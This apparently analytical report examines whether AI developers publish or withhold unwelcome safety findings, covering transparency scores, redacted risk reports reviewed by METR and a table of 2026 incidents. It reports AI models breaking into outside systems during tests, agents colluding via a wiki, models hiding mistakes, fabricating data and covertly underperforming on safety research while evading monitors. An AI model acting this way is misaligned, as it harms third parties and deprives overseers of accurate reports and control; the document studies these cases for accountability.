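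The two averages aren't comparable. The developers' average is below 1, which is possible only if skipped topics count as 0. The third-party average appears to leave skipped topics out, because weighting Reuel and colleagues' average scores for each region and topic by the number of evaluations gives 2.62 only if one ignores the topics that nobody evaluated. An academic paper that studies only bias, but does so thoroughly, therefore scores 3, while a developer that studies bias just as thoroughly and skips the other six topics averages 0.43. The researchers also found the third-party sources by searching for evaluations on these topics, so a source without one was unlikely to enter the sample. Outsiders have published a lot of detailed work on questions that developers skip, but we can't conclude that a typical outsider is more forthcoming than a typical developer.

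The scores also measure how much detail developers report, not how good their results are. A developer that published a very bad result on bias with a full account of its method would score 3, while one that wrote only that it checks for bias would score 1. Low scores therefore show that developers say little, but we need other evidence to tell whether they are hiding bad results.

Changes over time offer some of that evidence. Combining the paper's quarterly averages into years, weighted by the number of models, gives these scores for first-party reports at release:

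| Topic | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38 models) | 2024 (74 models) | January–September 2025 (47 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental costs | 1.59 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Privacy | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Environmental reporting fell steeply and reporting on bias fell by about a third from its 2023 level, while reporting on sensitive content changed little. The decline for bias is uncertain because the 11 models in the last quarter of the data averaged 1.09, the highest figure since early 2023.

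The mix of developers changed over these years, so it's safer to follow individual companies. Meta scored 3 on bias for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but no more than 1 for any of its next four releases. On environmental costs, it scored 3 for six of its seven releases, against the general trend. Google scored 3 on environmental costs for a model called GLaM in 2021 and 2 for the first two generations of Gemma, a family of smaller models that people can download. It evidently knew how to report these costs, but it scored 0 for all four versions of Gemini, its flagship. Google may have been embarrassed by Gemini's emissions, and it may also have wanted to keep rivals from working out how much computing power had gone into training.

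In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues held anonymous interviews of about half an hour each with people at for-profit and non-profit developers. One person at a for-profit developer said the environment had become a touchy subject and that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything." Another called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. The same person said developers often run evaluations only when the results would help sell the product or affect business metrics, or when regulation requires them.

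These remarks support the idea that developers keep quiet to protect their image. But there were few interviewees, and the first was talking about companies in general. It is also unclear from that remark whether the companies had measured their emissions and withheld the figures or had chosen not to measure them. The last remark is about tests that nobody ran.

Other interviewees described practical obstacles. One said that most of these topics lack meaningful evaluations and that designing new ones takes a very long time. Someone at a non-profit developer mentioned a shortage of research staff. Another said that some companies that rent out computing power won't reveal where their data centres are, which makes it hard to work out a model's environmental impact.

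Comparing companies with organisations that have less to sell helps to separate these explanations. Over all seven topics, non-profits and companies scored almost the same (0.56 and 0.55), although non-profits should report much more if commercial embarrassment were the main reason for silence. Academic developers did only somewhat better at 0.77, and government-affiliated developers scored just 0.36. A lack of methods and staff could explain low scores in all four groups. On environmental costs, however, academic developers averaged 1.50 and non-profits 1.33, while companies averaged 0.57. Commercial motives therefore explain silence about the environment better than silence about privacy, where every group scored poorly.

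Worry about reputation can also make a company test more. One interviewee said companies concentrate on toxic output because their risk managers understand it, whereas harm from bias is less obvious to them. Another pointed out that sensitive content is easier to define and measure. This would explain why companies kept reporting on it. Their continued reporting also fits disclosure theory, in which a firm publishes results that its readers expect to see.

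Outsiders can fill only some of the gaps. Only about 12% of first-party reports mentioned the labour of data workers and content moderators, and third-party sources had almost nothing on it. A researcher can test a chatbot for stereotypes without the company's help, but can't find out how many people labelled its training data, or in which countries, unless the company discloses it.

### Counting silence

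The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 indicators that go well beyond safety, from how a company builds a model to how it distributes it. The average score fell from 58 in the 2024 edition to 40 in the 2025 edition, but the criteria and the set of companies also changed. Harder criteria or new, more secretive companies could lower the average that much without any company becoming more secretive. For example, if ten companies averaged 58 and didn't change, adding five with an average of 4 would lower the overall average to 40. The drop is therefore weak evidence of a trend, but the 2025 score does show that companies, on average, failed to satisfy most of the indicators.

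A count of Chinese models found much less disclosure, though it covered a narrower question. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The companies included Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to 31 specific models, and the companies had published results for only nine of these by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 had some disclosure but no result for the specific model.

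The number of releases without reported safety tests may overstate how little these companies disclose. The nine companies made 857 releases in under six years, and many are probably different sizes or versions of the same model. A company that tested only the largest version would have no results to report for the others. SemiAnalysis also acknowledged that the companies could have run tests privately.

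If companies were publishing good results and hiding bad ones, we would expect more published safety results than this, since some of the 857 models would surely have done well on some safety test. Either the companies ran few tests, or they saw little benefit in publishing even a good result. The second explanation fits the version of disclosure theory in which publishing has a cost. If customers don't reward a good safety score, companies have no reason to bear even a small cost to publish one. Some of the same companies do publish capability scores, and CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's and Z.ai's scores on a few well-known benchmarks.

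The count has no American comparison group, so it can't show that Chinese developers are more secretive than American ones. On Reuel and colleagues' scale for social impacts, DeepSeek averaged 0.77, slightly more than OpenAI at 0.74 and well above Anthropic at 0.51. Much of DeepSeek's score came from its reporting of financial costs, and the scale doesn't cover tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Reuel and colleagues also left out developers' joint evaluations with government institutes and specialist testers, because most were about subjects like biosecurity. A ranking of developers by openness therefore depends a good deal on which kind of safety it covers.

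### Results with the safeguards on

A published safety result can also conceal a risk if the developer tested the model only with its safeguards on. Suppose a model gives useful answers to 5% of questions about making chemical weapons. That figure doesn't show whether the model is unable to answer the rest or is able to but refuses. Someone who steals the model or bypasses its safeguards would gain very little in the first case, but possibly a great deal in the second.

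For this reason, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, argued that developers should publish both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results. The researchers compared four models that were already available. They couldn't get versions without safeguards, so they measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions that were relevant to weapons but harmless enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone trying to build a weapon might make, and recorded how often each model complied.

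| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about equally often, so a reader who saw only those rates would think they were about equally safe, although o1 knew far more and would be more dangerous if its safeguards failed. Knowledge scores alone wouldn't be enough either, because GPT-4o scored about the same as o1 but complied with half of the dangerous requests. Bowen and colleagues stressed that this was a demonstration, not a formal safety evaluation.

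They also looked at what developers had reported for models of that generation. OpenAI had published both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results for o1, while Google had published only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused, but gave no results with the safeguards on. Meta offered one vague sentence about the weapons tests it said it had run on Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1. One would expect a company that wanted to look safe to make Google's choice rather than Anthropic's, because results that show a model's dangerous knowledge are usually the more alarming ones.

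Reporting has since improved in at least one prominent case. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives the coronavirus test scores of both the ordinary and the helpful-only version, so readers can see that refusals did not cause the ordinary model's low score.

Even complete results don't show that a model is safe unless the developer explains what result would have been worrying. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2025 that the companies' test reports mostly don't support the conclusions the companies draw from them. His main complaint was that models often scored high on tests of dangerous abilities, yet the companies concluded that the models were safe without explaining why.

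The GPT-6 Astra card partly answers this complaint. OpenAI printed a warning threshold beside the coronavirus scores, so readers can see that the model scored well below it, though they still have to judge whether the threshold is set correctly. On hacking, the model scored high, and OpenAI reached the unwelcome conclusion that it belonged at the "Critical" level.

The complaint applies better to part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). Some of that evidence came from an internal survey about the use of the model, which METR thought had too small a sample, poor framing and answer options that were too coarse.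 Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

METR probably would have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had accumulated since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR revised its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make, but in the revised version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it still thought that the report didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic's claim was probably true, so the problem was a weak argument rather than a hidden bad result, and judging a developer only by whether its conclusions are correct would miss it.

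### What METR saw in the private versions

An outsider can come close to testing directly for selective reporting by reading what the developer didn't publish. METR has done this for Anthropic several times. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. METR agreed with the company that there was a very low but not negligible risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. In March 2026, METR read an unredacted report on the same risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) described the evidence as "generally clearly represented" but said more analysis would help in places.

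METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR wrote that the companies hadn't redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where it had noted otherwise. In these cases, the presence of redactions didn't reliably indicate whether the private evidence was worse.

The results were less favourable for the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. METR reviewed two sections after reading the private version. The first was about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited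 abilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The private report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may still have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a detailed account of what a monitor missed could help someone evade it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, so the public did learn that the withheld examples made the monitoring look worse.

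The second section covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

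The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false, and part of what it left out would have strengthened it. But it didn't tell readers how uncertain the company was. Commercial secrecy doesn't explain this omission very well, because a rival that has been told "not yet 2" learns little more from "possibly above 2". The difference could matter to a regulator, though. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

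### The redacted evidence on faster AI research

METR also investigated the speed-up for itself between August and October, using internal data and interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. Unlike the figure in the risk report, this estimate includes the effect of causes other than AI, such as hiring. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

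Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the kinds of material that METR saw but couldn't describe:

- key intermediate measures of progress
- estimates of progress in algorithms, which let a developer get more from the same computing power
- details of possible bottlenecks
- details of Anthropic's forecasts

The public got the analysis of benchmark scores. METR's main estimate was that progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

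Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. In a post that Brinsa quotes, Sam McCandlish, the company's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

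The redacted evidence seems to have been ambiguous, rather than simply better or worse than what the public saw. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) took METR to be implying that the full case for acceleration was stronger than the part it could publish. That is possible, but METR's overall figure of about 2 is very close to the 1.9 it got from the published benchmark analysis, so the redacted evidence probably didn't change the estimate much. It may have made METR more confident in that estimate.

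Rapid acceleration, like a high score on a hacking test, is bad news to some readers and good news to others, such as investors. The methods that sped up Anthropic's research the most are the ones rivals would most like to copy. A company would therefore redact much the same pages whether it wanted to hide alarming evidence or only to protect its lead. Anthropic's stated reason may well be the real one, but worried readers would still be unable to see what was redacted.

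METR planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Even METR therefore can't say whether the result would have embarrassed the company. Bot Mutiny notes that METR disclosed the omission. Without that disclosure, nobody outside would have known about it.

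These comparisons are few, and most involve one company that chose to give METR access. A developer with more to hide would be less likely to do so. METR also has a reason to criticise less, since it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Both factors would tend to make the gap between private and public versions look smaller than it is across the industry.

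On the other hand, Anthropic left plenty of unflattering material in the public version of its August report, which suggests that it does not routinely cut whatever looks bad. The section on misalignment lists its own limitations, including that the models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses several admissions, including that Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and that agents with access to sensitive resources had run unmonitored.

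However, many people may still miss an admission after it is published. Most of the press coverage led with Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* judged the disclosure in its headline to be the most serious. Anthropic had put that disclosure in the fourth section of the report.

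## Incidents and unwelcome findings: who made them public

A developer can keep a poor test score private indefinitely, but an incident often leaves traces on somebody else's computers. In 2026, AI models broke into outside organisations' systems several times while developers were testing the models' hacking skills. A victim revealed one of these cases, a newspaper another, and developers several. The table lists them with other incidents and unwelcome findings from that year, in the order they became public.

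| Case | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Who disclosed it first | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol deletes users' files and databases | By 12 July | By 12 July | Users | Their own losses |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | From 11 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role on 21 July) | Hugging Face | It detected the intrusion |
| An OpenAI model built for long tasks misbehaves in internal use | Before 20 July | 20 July | OpenAI | No known outside prompt |
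| Claude models break into three organisations' systems | From April | 30 July | Anthropic | A search that followed OpenAI's disclosure |
| Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions online in a UK government test | By 4 August | 4 August | UK AI Security Institute | Its own testing |
| A Meta model breaks into another company | By 5 August | 5 August | Meta | Unclear, but rivals had just disclosed similar cases |
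| OpenAI agents post thousands of messages on a German wiki | From 24 May | 4 September | Independent researchers | They found the posts |
| A Claude model breaks into outside systems (the fourth case) | January | 9 September | Anthropic | It found the case while preparing transcripts for METR |
| OpenAI models hide mistakes and make up data, among other failures (six reports) | In the previous six months | 16 September | OpenAI | A reporting policy it had promised after the wiki case |
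| Gemini gets into three companies' systems | May | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* | The newspaper approached Google |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September | 28 September | *The Wall Street Journal* | The newspaper's reporting |
| GPT-6 Astra does worse work on safety research without admitting it | By 4 November | 4 November | OpenAI | No known outside prompt |

Developers were the first to disclose in six of the 12 rows, but that doesn't mean they disclose half of their failures. The share in the table also depends on the counting method. If each Claude break-in, each company that Gemini got into and each of OpenAI's six reports counts separately, developers were first in 13 of 21 cases. The circumstances of each disclosure are more informative than the total.

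### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a large website for sharing AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its infrastructure. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that it did not know which model was responsible, and that it had reported the attack to the police and brought in outside forensic specialists.

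The models were OpenAI's. During an internal test of hacking ability, they had searched for the answers on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began investigating after a security alert on 19 July, made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July and published its role the next day. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference to describe how the company found out. OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

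OpenAI took about a day to admit responsibility. But by then Hugging Face, the victim, had gone public and investigators were looking for the culprit, so staying silent would have been very risky. We can't tell from this case what OpenAI would have done if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

On 28 July, OpenAI added that its models had also used four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. In its technical report of 26 August, it made the more embarrassing disclosure that an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the report's account of a monitoring alert on 27 June, after which the staff on call decided that the test could continue. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

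Outsiders would have had trouble discovering either warning, so disclosing them counts in the company's favour. But METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their own investigation on the same day, and Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena that week. OpenAI therefore had good reason to release the awkward facts before someone else did.

### How Anthropic found its four cases

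Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, to find out whether Claude models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which this could have happened. Within a day, the company had found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500.

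In all three cases, a configuration error had left the test machines online. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, knew about the error. Anthropic notified Irregular and started contacting the affected organisations on 27 July, then published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and they were missing from the public record for more than two months. Anthropic had not been looking for such failures, so nobody could have decided whether to report or withhold them.

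Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. To publish quickly, the company had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the agent missed a set of tests that had also been online. Anthropic came across these in August while collecting transcripts for METR's planned investigation. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic published the results on 9 September, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* pointed out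 that the January case had gone unnoticed until August.

The wider search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but four is a small number. A method that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like, and an unfamiliar kind of incident might be harder to spot. In a separate check, the company ran some of its new monitors on the three original incidents, and one type of monitor missed the most serious one. Anthropic counted only incidents of "similar or worse severity", so there may have been milder ones.

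In the September report, Anthropic also retracted part of what it had written in July. It had first judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, because the models' written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that they were attacking real systems. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' own account of what they believed.

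In July, Anthropic took some comfort from its most recent model having stopped an attack once it recognised that the target was real. Anthropic later issued a correction after re-running the model from different points in the transcript and finding that it usually carried on with the attack. The July account was accurate, but the model's stopping may have been luck, much like a lucky score.

Anthropic blamed the early mistakes on its wish to disclose quickly. That is believable, since it published six days after finding the incidents and also used the July post to criticise the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case. A single misjudgement in the company's favour isn't enough to show a bias, but a prompt disclosure can still be too generous to the developer. Someone who read only the July post would have formed too favourable a view.

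### Companies with the same problem

Irregular also tested models for other developers, and the same security problems led to similar incidents. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular had notified all the relevant companies in late July. This allows an unusually good comparison, because several companies learned of much the same kind of failure at about the same time.

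Anthropic published its cases on 30 July. Meta followed on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google didn't announce anything, but on 18 September it confirmed a story in *The Wall Street Journal* that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May. The confirmation came about four months after the incidents and roughly seven weeks after Irregular's warning.

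Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Journal* and The Verge, states that Google did not consider the episode an example of misalignment. Google regarded Gemini's behaviour as appropriate because, by its account, Gemini had mistaken real companies for part of the exercise and stopped each time. Google had not told the public about the episode, but Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering, told reporters that her team had contacted the affected companies.

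Google's reason doesn't explain why it acted differently from Anthropic. In July, Anthropic also thought its incidents were mostly operational failures, and one of its models had also stopped, but it published all of them. Google's incidents seem to have been milder, which may have made silence easier to justify but would also have made disclosure less damaging. In the economic models, firms do publish news that is only slightly bad.

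OpenAI stayed quiet about its agents' activity on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned wiki for German software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts there. The agents had used the site to share answers to tasks they were supposed to do separately. They first posted on 24 May. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's San Francisco network began browsing the site as a person would, and the posting stopped the next day. Someone at the company therefore probably knew about the posts 75 days before the researchers published their findings on 4 September.

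OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. It said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and covered it in publications such as system cards, whereas the Hugging Face break-in had gone through its process for security incidents. Google had kept its case from the public for the opposite reason, that it wasn't misalignment. Both explanations may be sincere. But if a company can choose how to categorize a failure, and only some categories lead to prompt disclosure, the failure can stay private without the company deciding to hide it.

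### Failures that developers published themselves

OpenAI has also reported failures that outsiders would have struggled to discover. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI had trained to work on problems for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught, and the company paused access while it built new tests and monitoring. OpenAI published the post on 20 July, the same day it learned of its part in the Hugging Face attack. It had presumably written most of the post before then, so the attack is unlikely to have prompted the post. OpenAI had still published the good news first, announcing the model's success in mathematics about two months earlier.

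OpenAI began a more systematic effort on 16 September, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, summarises them as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company was also introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally. Internal reporting matters because the people who decide what to publish can't disclose a failure they never hear about. In May, one OpenAI team saw early signs of the Hugging Face problem, but leaders handling a related security incident in July did not grasp the significance of those signs.

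The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI had promised it right after outsiders exposed the wiki episode. OpenAI also chose the six cases, and readers don't know how many others it considered. The reports therefore show that OpenAI will publish some of the bad news about its models, but not what share of it.

The best example of a developer publishing its own failure is "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", which OpenAI released on 4 November. It reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling the user. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. The company then gave it matched coding tasks, and it completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were framed as safety research and about 16% when they were framed as research on making models more capable. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

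OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about some of the work, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and thought that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. It also reported that its monitors had mostly missed the behaviour, that the gap had grown during training, and that it had not found the exact cause. None of this helps a company that wants customers to trust its model or regulators to trust its monitoring.

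OpenAI published a serious failure on a private test without any sign that the news was about to leak. This comes close to the evidence that would distinguish a reputation for candour from the ordinary disclosure models. The match isn't perfect, because the staff who had seen the failure could have talked, and OpenAI had launched the model in September, so people had been using it for weeks before they could read about the problem. Still, the disclosure is very hard to reconcile with the claim that developers simply hide bad results.

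Anthropic has published criticism of its own reporting. Before releasing its August risk report, it gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. The Next Web reported that Claude's review called the section it examined candid and largely faithful, but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that would have been among the most informative about its models' alignment. Anthropic printed these objections but kept the redaction, so the public knows little about the incident beyond its existence.

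AI developers can also warn of a problem before it harms anyone. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) notes that OpenAI had warned of potential risks before developers using the model reported that it had deleted their work.

Test results are much less likely to become public if the model is never released. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. The public learned of this on 28 September from *The Wall Street Journal*, whose story Reuters summarised in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

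Withdrawing the model was probably the responsible decision, and a company might want credit for it. But a developer that cancels a release because of bad safety results usually has no system card in which to report them. The safety results in published system cards will therefore look better than those of all the models tested, even if every card is complete.

### Candour, pressure or publicity

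The first explanation for these disclosures is that developers are trying to be honest about their failures. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, published in July, Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with this kind of honesty, writing that the company had "done a good thing" by pausing the long-running model and telling the public. Mowshowitz also complained that OpenAI did not seem to grasp how serious the problem was.

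Candour explains that case and the report on covert underperformance well. It also fits Anthropic's decision to search for break-ins that the victims hadn't noticed. It does not fit Google's silence about Gemini or OpenAI's silence about the wiki, unless both companies thought the public had no interest in knowing.

A second explanation is that outsiders force developers to disclose, or that developers expect the news to come out anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face attack, security researchers, executives and much of the AI industry wanted OpenAI to publish its side of the story. Such pressure also helps explain the timing of the six misalignment reports. It may even have influenced Anthropic's disclosure of its fourth case, because METR was about to receive the transcripts and could have found the incident on its own.

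This explanation can't be tested if any secret known to several employees counts as an expected leak. A more useful version predicts that developers will publish what outsiders are likely to discover and keep the rest private. The report on covert underperformance counts against that version because outsiders were unlikely to discover what it disclosed. The Gemini case also counts against it, because Google waited even though it had good reason to expect the story to come out. By August, Irregular and the affected companies knew about the incidents, rivals had published similar ones, and journalists were interested in the subject.

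The third explanation is that frightening findings are good advertising. A model that can break into a company must be powerful, and a developer that warns about powerful models may gain influence over how governments regulate them. This suspicion was common after Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had misused its coding tool. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, publicly accused the people behind such studies of trying to scare governments into regulating open models out of existence. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic AI espionage disclosure* summarises an analysis by the consultancy Thoughtworks. Thoughtworks discussed scepticism among security specialists and the "commercial narrative" around the report, but thought the underlying problem was real.

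Some of the wording in the 2026 disclosures supports this view. In its first announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) wrote of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. Anthropic cited its incidents as a reason to support a coordinated slowdown in AI development, a policy it favours. The chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim, also used a quotation in OpenAI's announcement to argue for open AI development.

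Publicity is less convincing as a reason for disclosing incidents at all. Anthropic stressed in July that its models had used only basic techniques, which would be an odd emphasis if it wanted to impress people. Reporting that a model secretly does poor work doesn't promote it well either. And if break-ins were good for business, Google would have had little reason to leave the announcement to a newspaper. The evidence fits better with companies disclosing for other reasons and then describing the incident in a way that suits them.

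No single motive explains every case in the table. OpenAI alone behaved differently from case to case. It took a day to disclose its part in the Hugging Face attack, left outsiders to reveal the wiki episode, and later published an embarrassing finding that few people could have known about.

### Why known cases don't give a rate

Known incidents, like published test results, don't show how many others were never made public. A company with twelve known failures could have had only those twelve, or 120.

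In principle, one could estimate the total number of incidents the way ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose developers disclose 20 incidents, journalists find ten, and five are on both lists. The developers' list contains half of what the journalists found, so it probably contains about half of all incidents. That would make about 40 in total, with 15 on neither list.

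But this method works only if the two lists are independent and every incident has a similar chance of being on them. Journalists have little reason to investigate a case that a company has already announced, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimated total too high. But a poor result on a private test may have almost no chance of reaching either list, which makes the estimate too low. One disclosure can also lead to others, as when OpenAI's prompted Anthropic's search. So the cluster of break-ins made public in the summer of 2026 doesn't show that such incidents had suddenly become common, since one of them dated from January.

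Some evidence suggests that unwelcome findings have gone unpublished. Former Google DeepMind researchers told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the company had grown more reluctant to publish research that might help competitors or reflect badly on Gemini. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a red-teaming study (one in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses) that the US government completed but never published. These accounts show that people sometimes withhold unwelcome findings, but not how often. When an incident is missing from the public record, the developer may still have reported it confidentially to a regulator.

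To estimate the share of its failures that a company publishes, someone would have to start with its internal records, newsworthy or not, and check which failures it had published. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts has come closest to this so far. Anthropic says it found four serious break-ins and published all four. Its agreement with METR allows an outside check by giving METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. The investigation was to run for eight weeks at first, with an extension if both organisations agreed.

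## What developers publish about the effects on users

If a student learns less with an AI tutor than they would have without one, probably nobody will notice, including the student, whereas a company may notice an AI agent breaking into its servers. Someone has to look for effects like the student's, and developers hold many of the records they would need. Developers share little of this information, and they scored poorly on usage and impact in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

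### Who holds the evidence

Customer stories are the easiest evidence to publish selectively, because the developer decides which customers to quote. Unhappy customers can publish their own stories, but only the developer has the full customer list and could survey everyone on it. Stories can also mislead when nobody selects them deliberately. In the University of Maryland's *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support*, the official who had overseen a pilot of the university's own AI study assistant said that "the anecdotal reports have been pretty good". In the trial that followed, grades were lower in classes with the assistant. The early reports may all have been true but unrepresentative, since people who like a tool are more likely to talk about it than people who never open it.

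Usage statistics come almost entirely from developers. They show how many people use a product, but not whether it helps them. People who get nothing from a product tend to stop using it, so an average for current users leaves them out.

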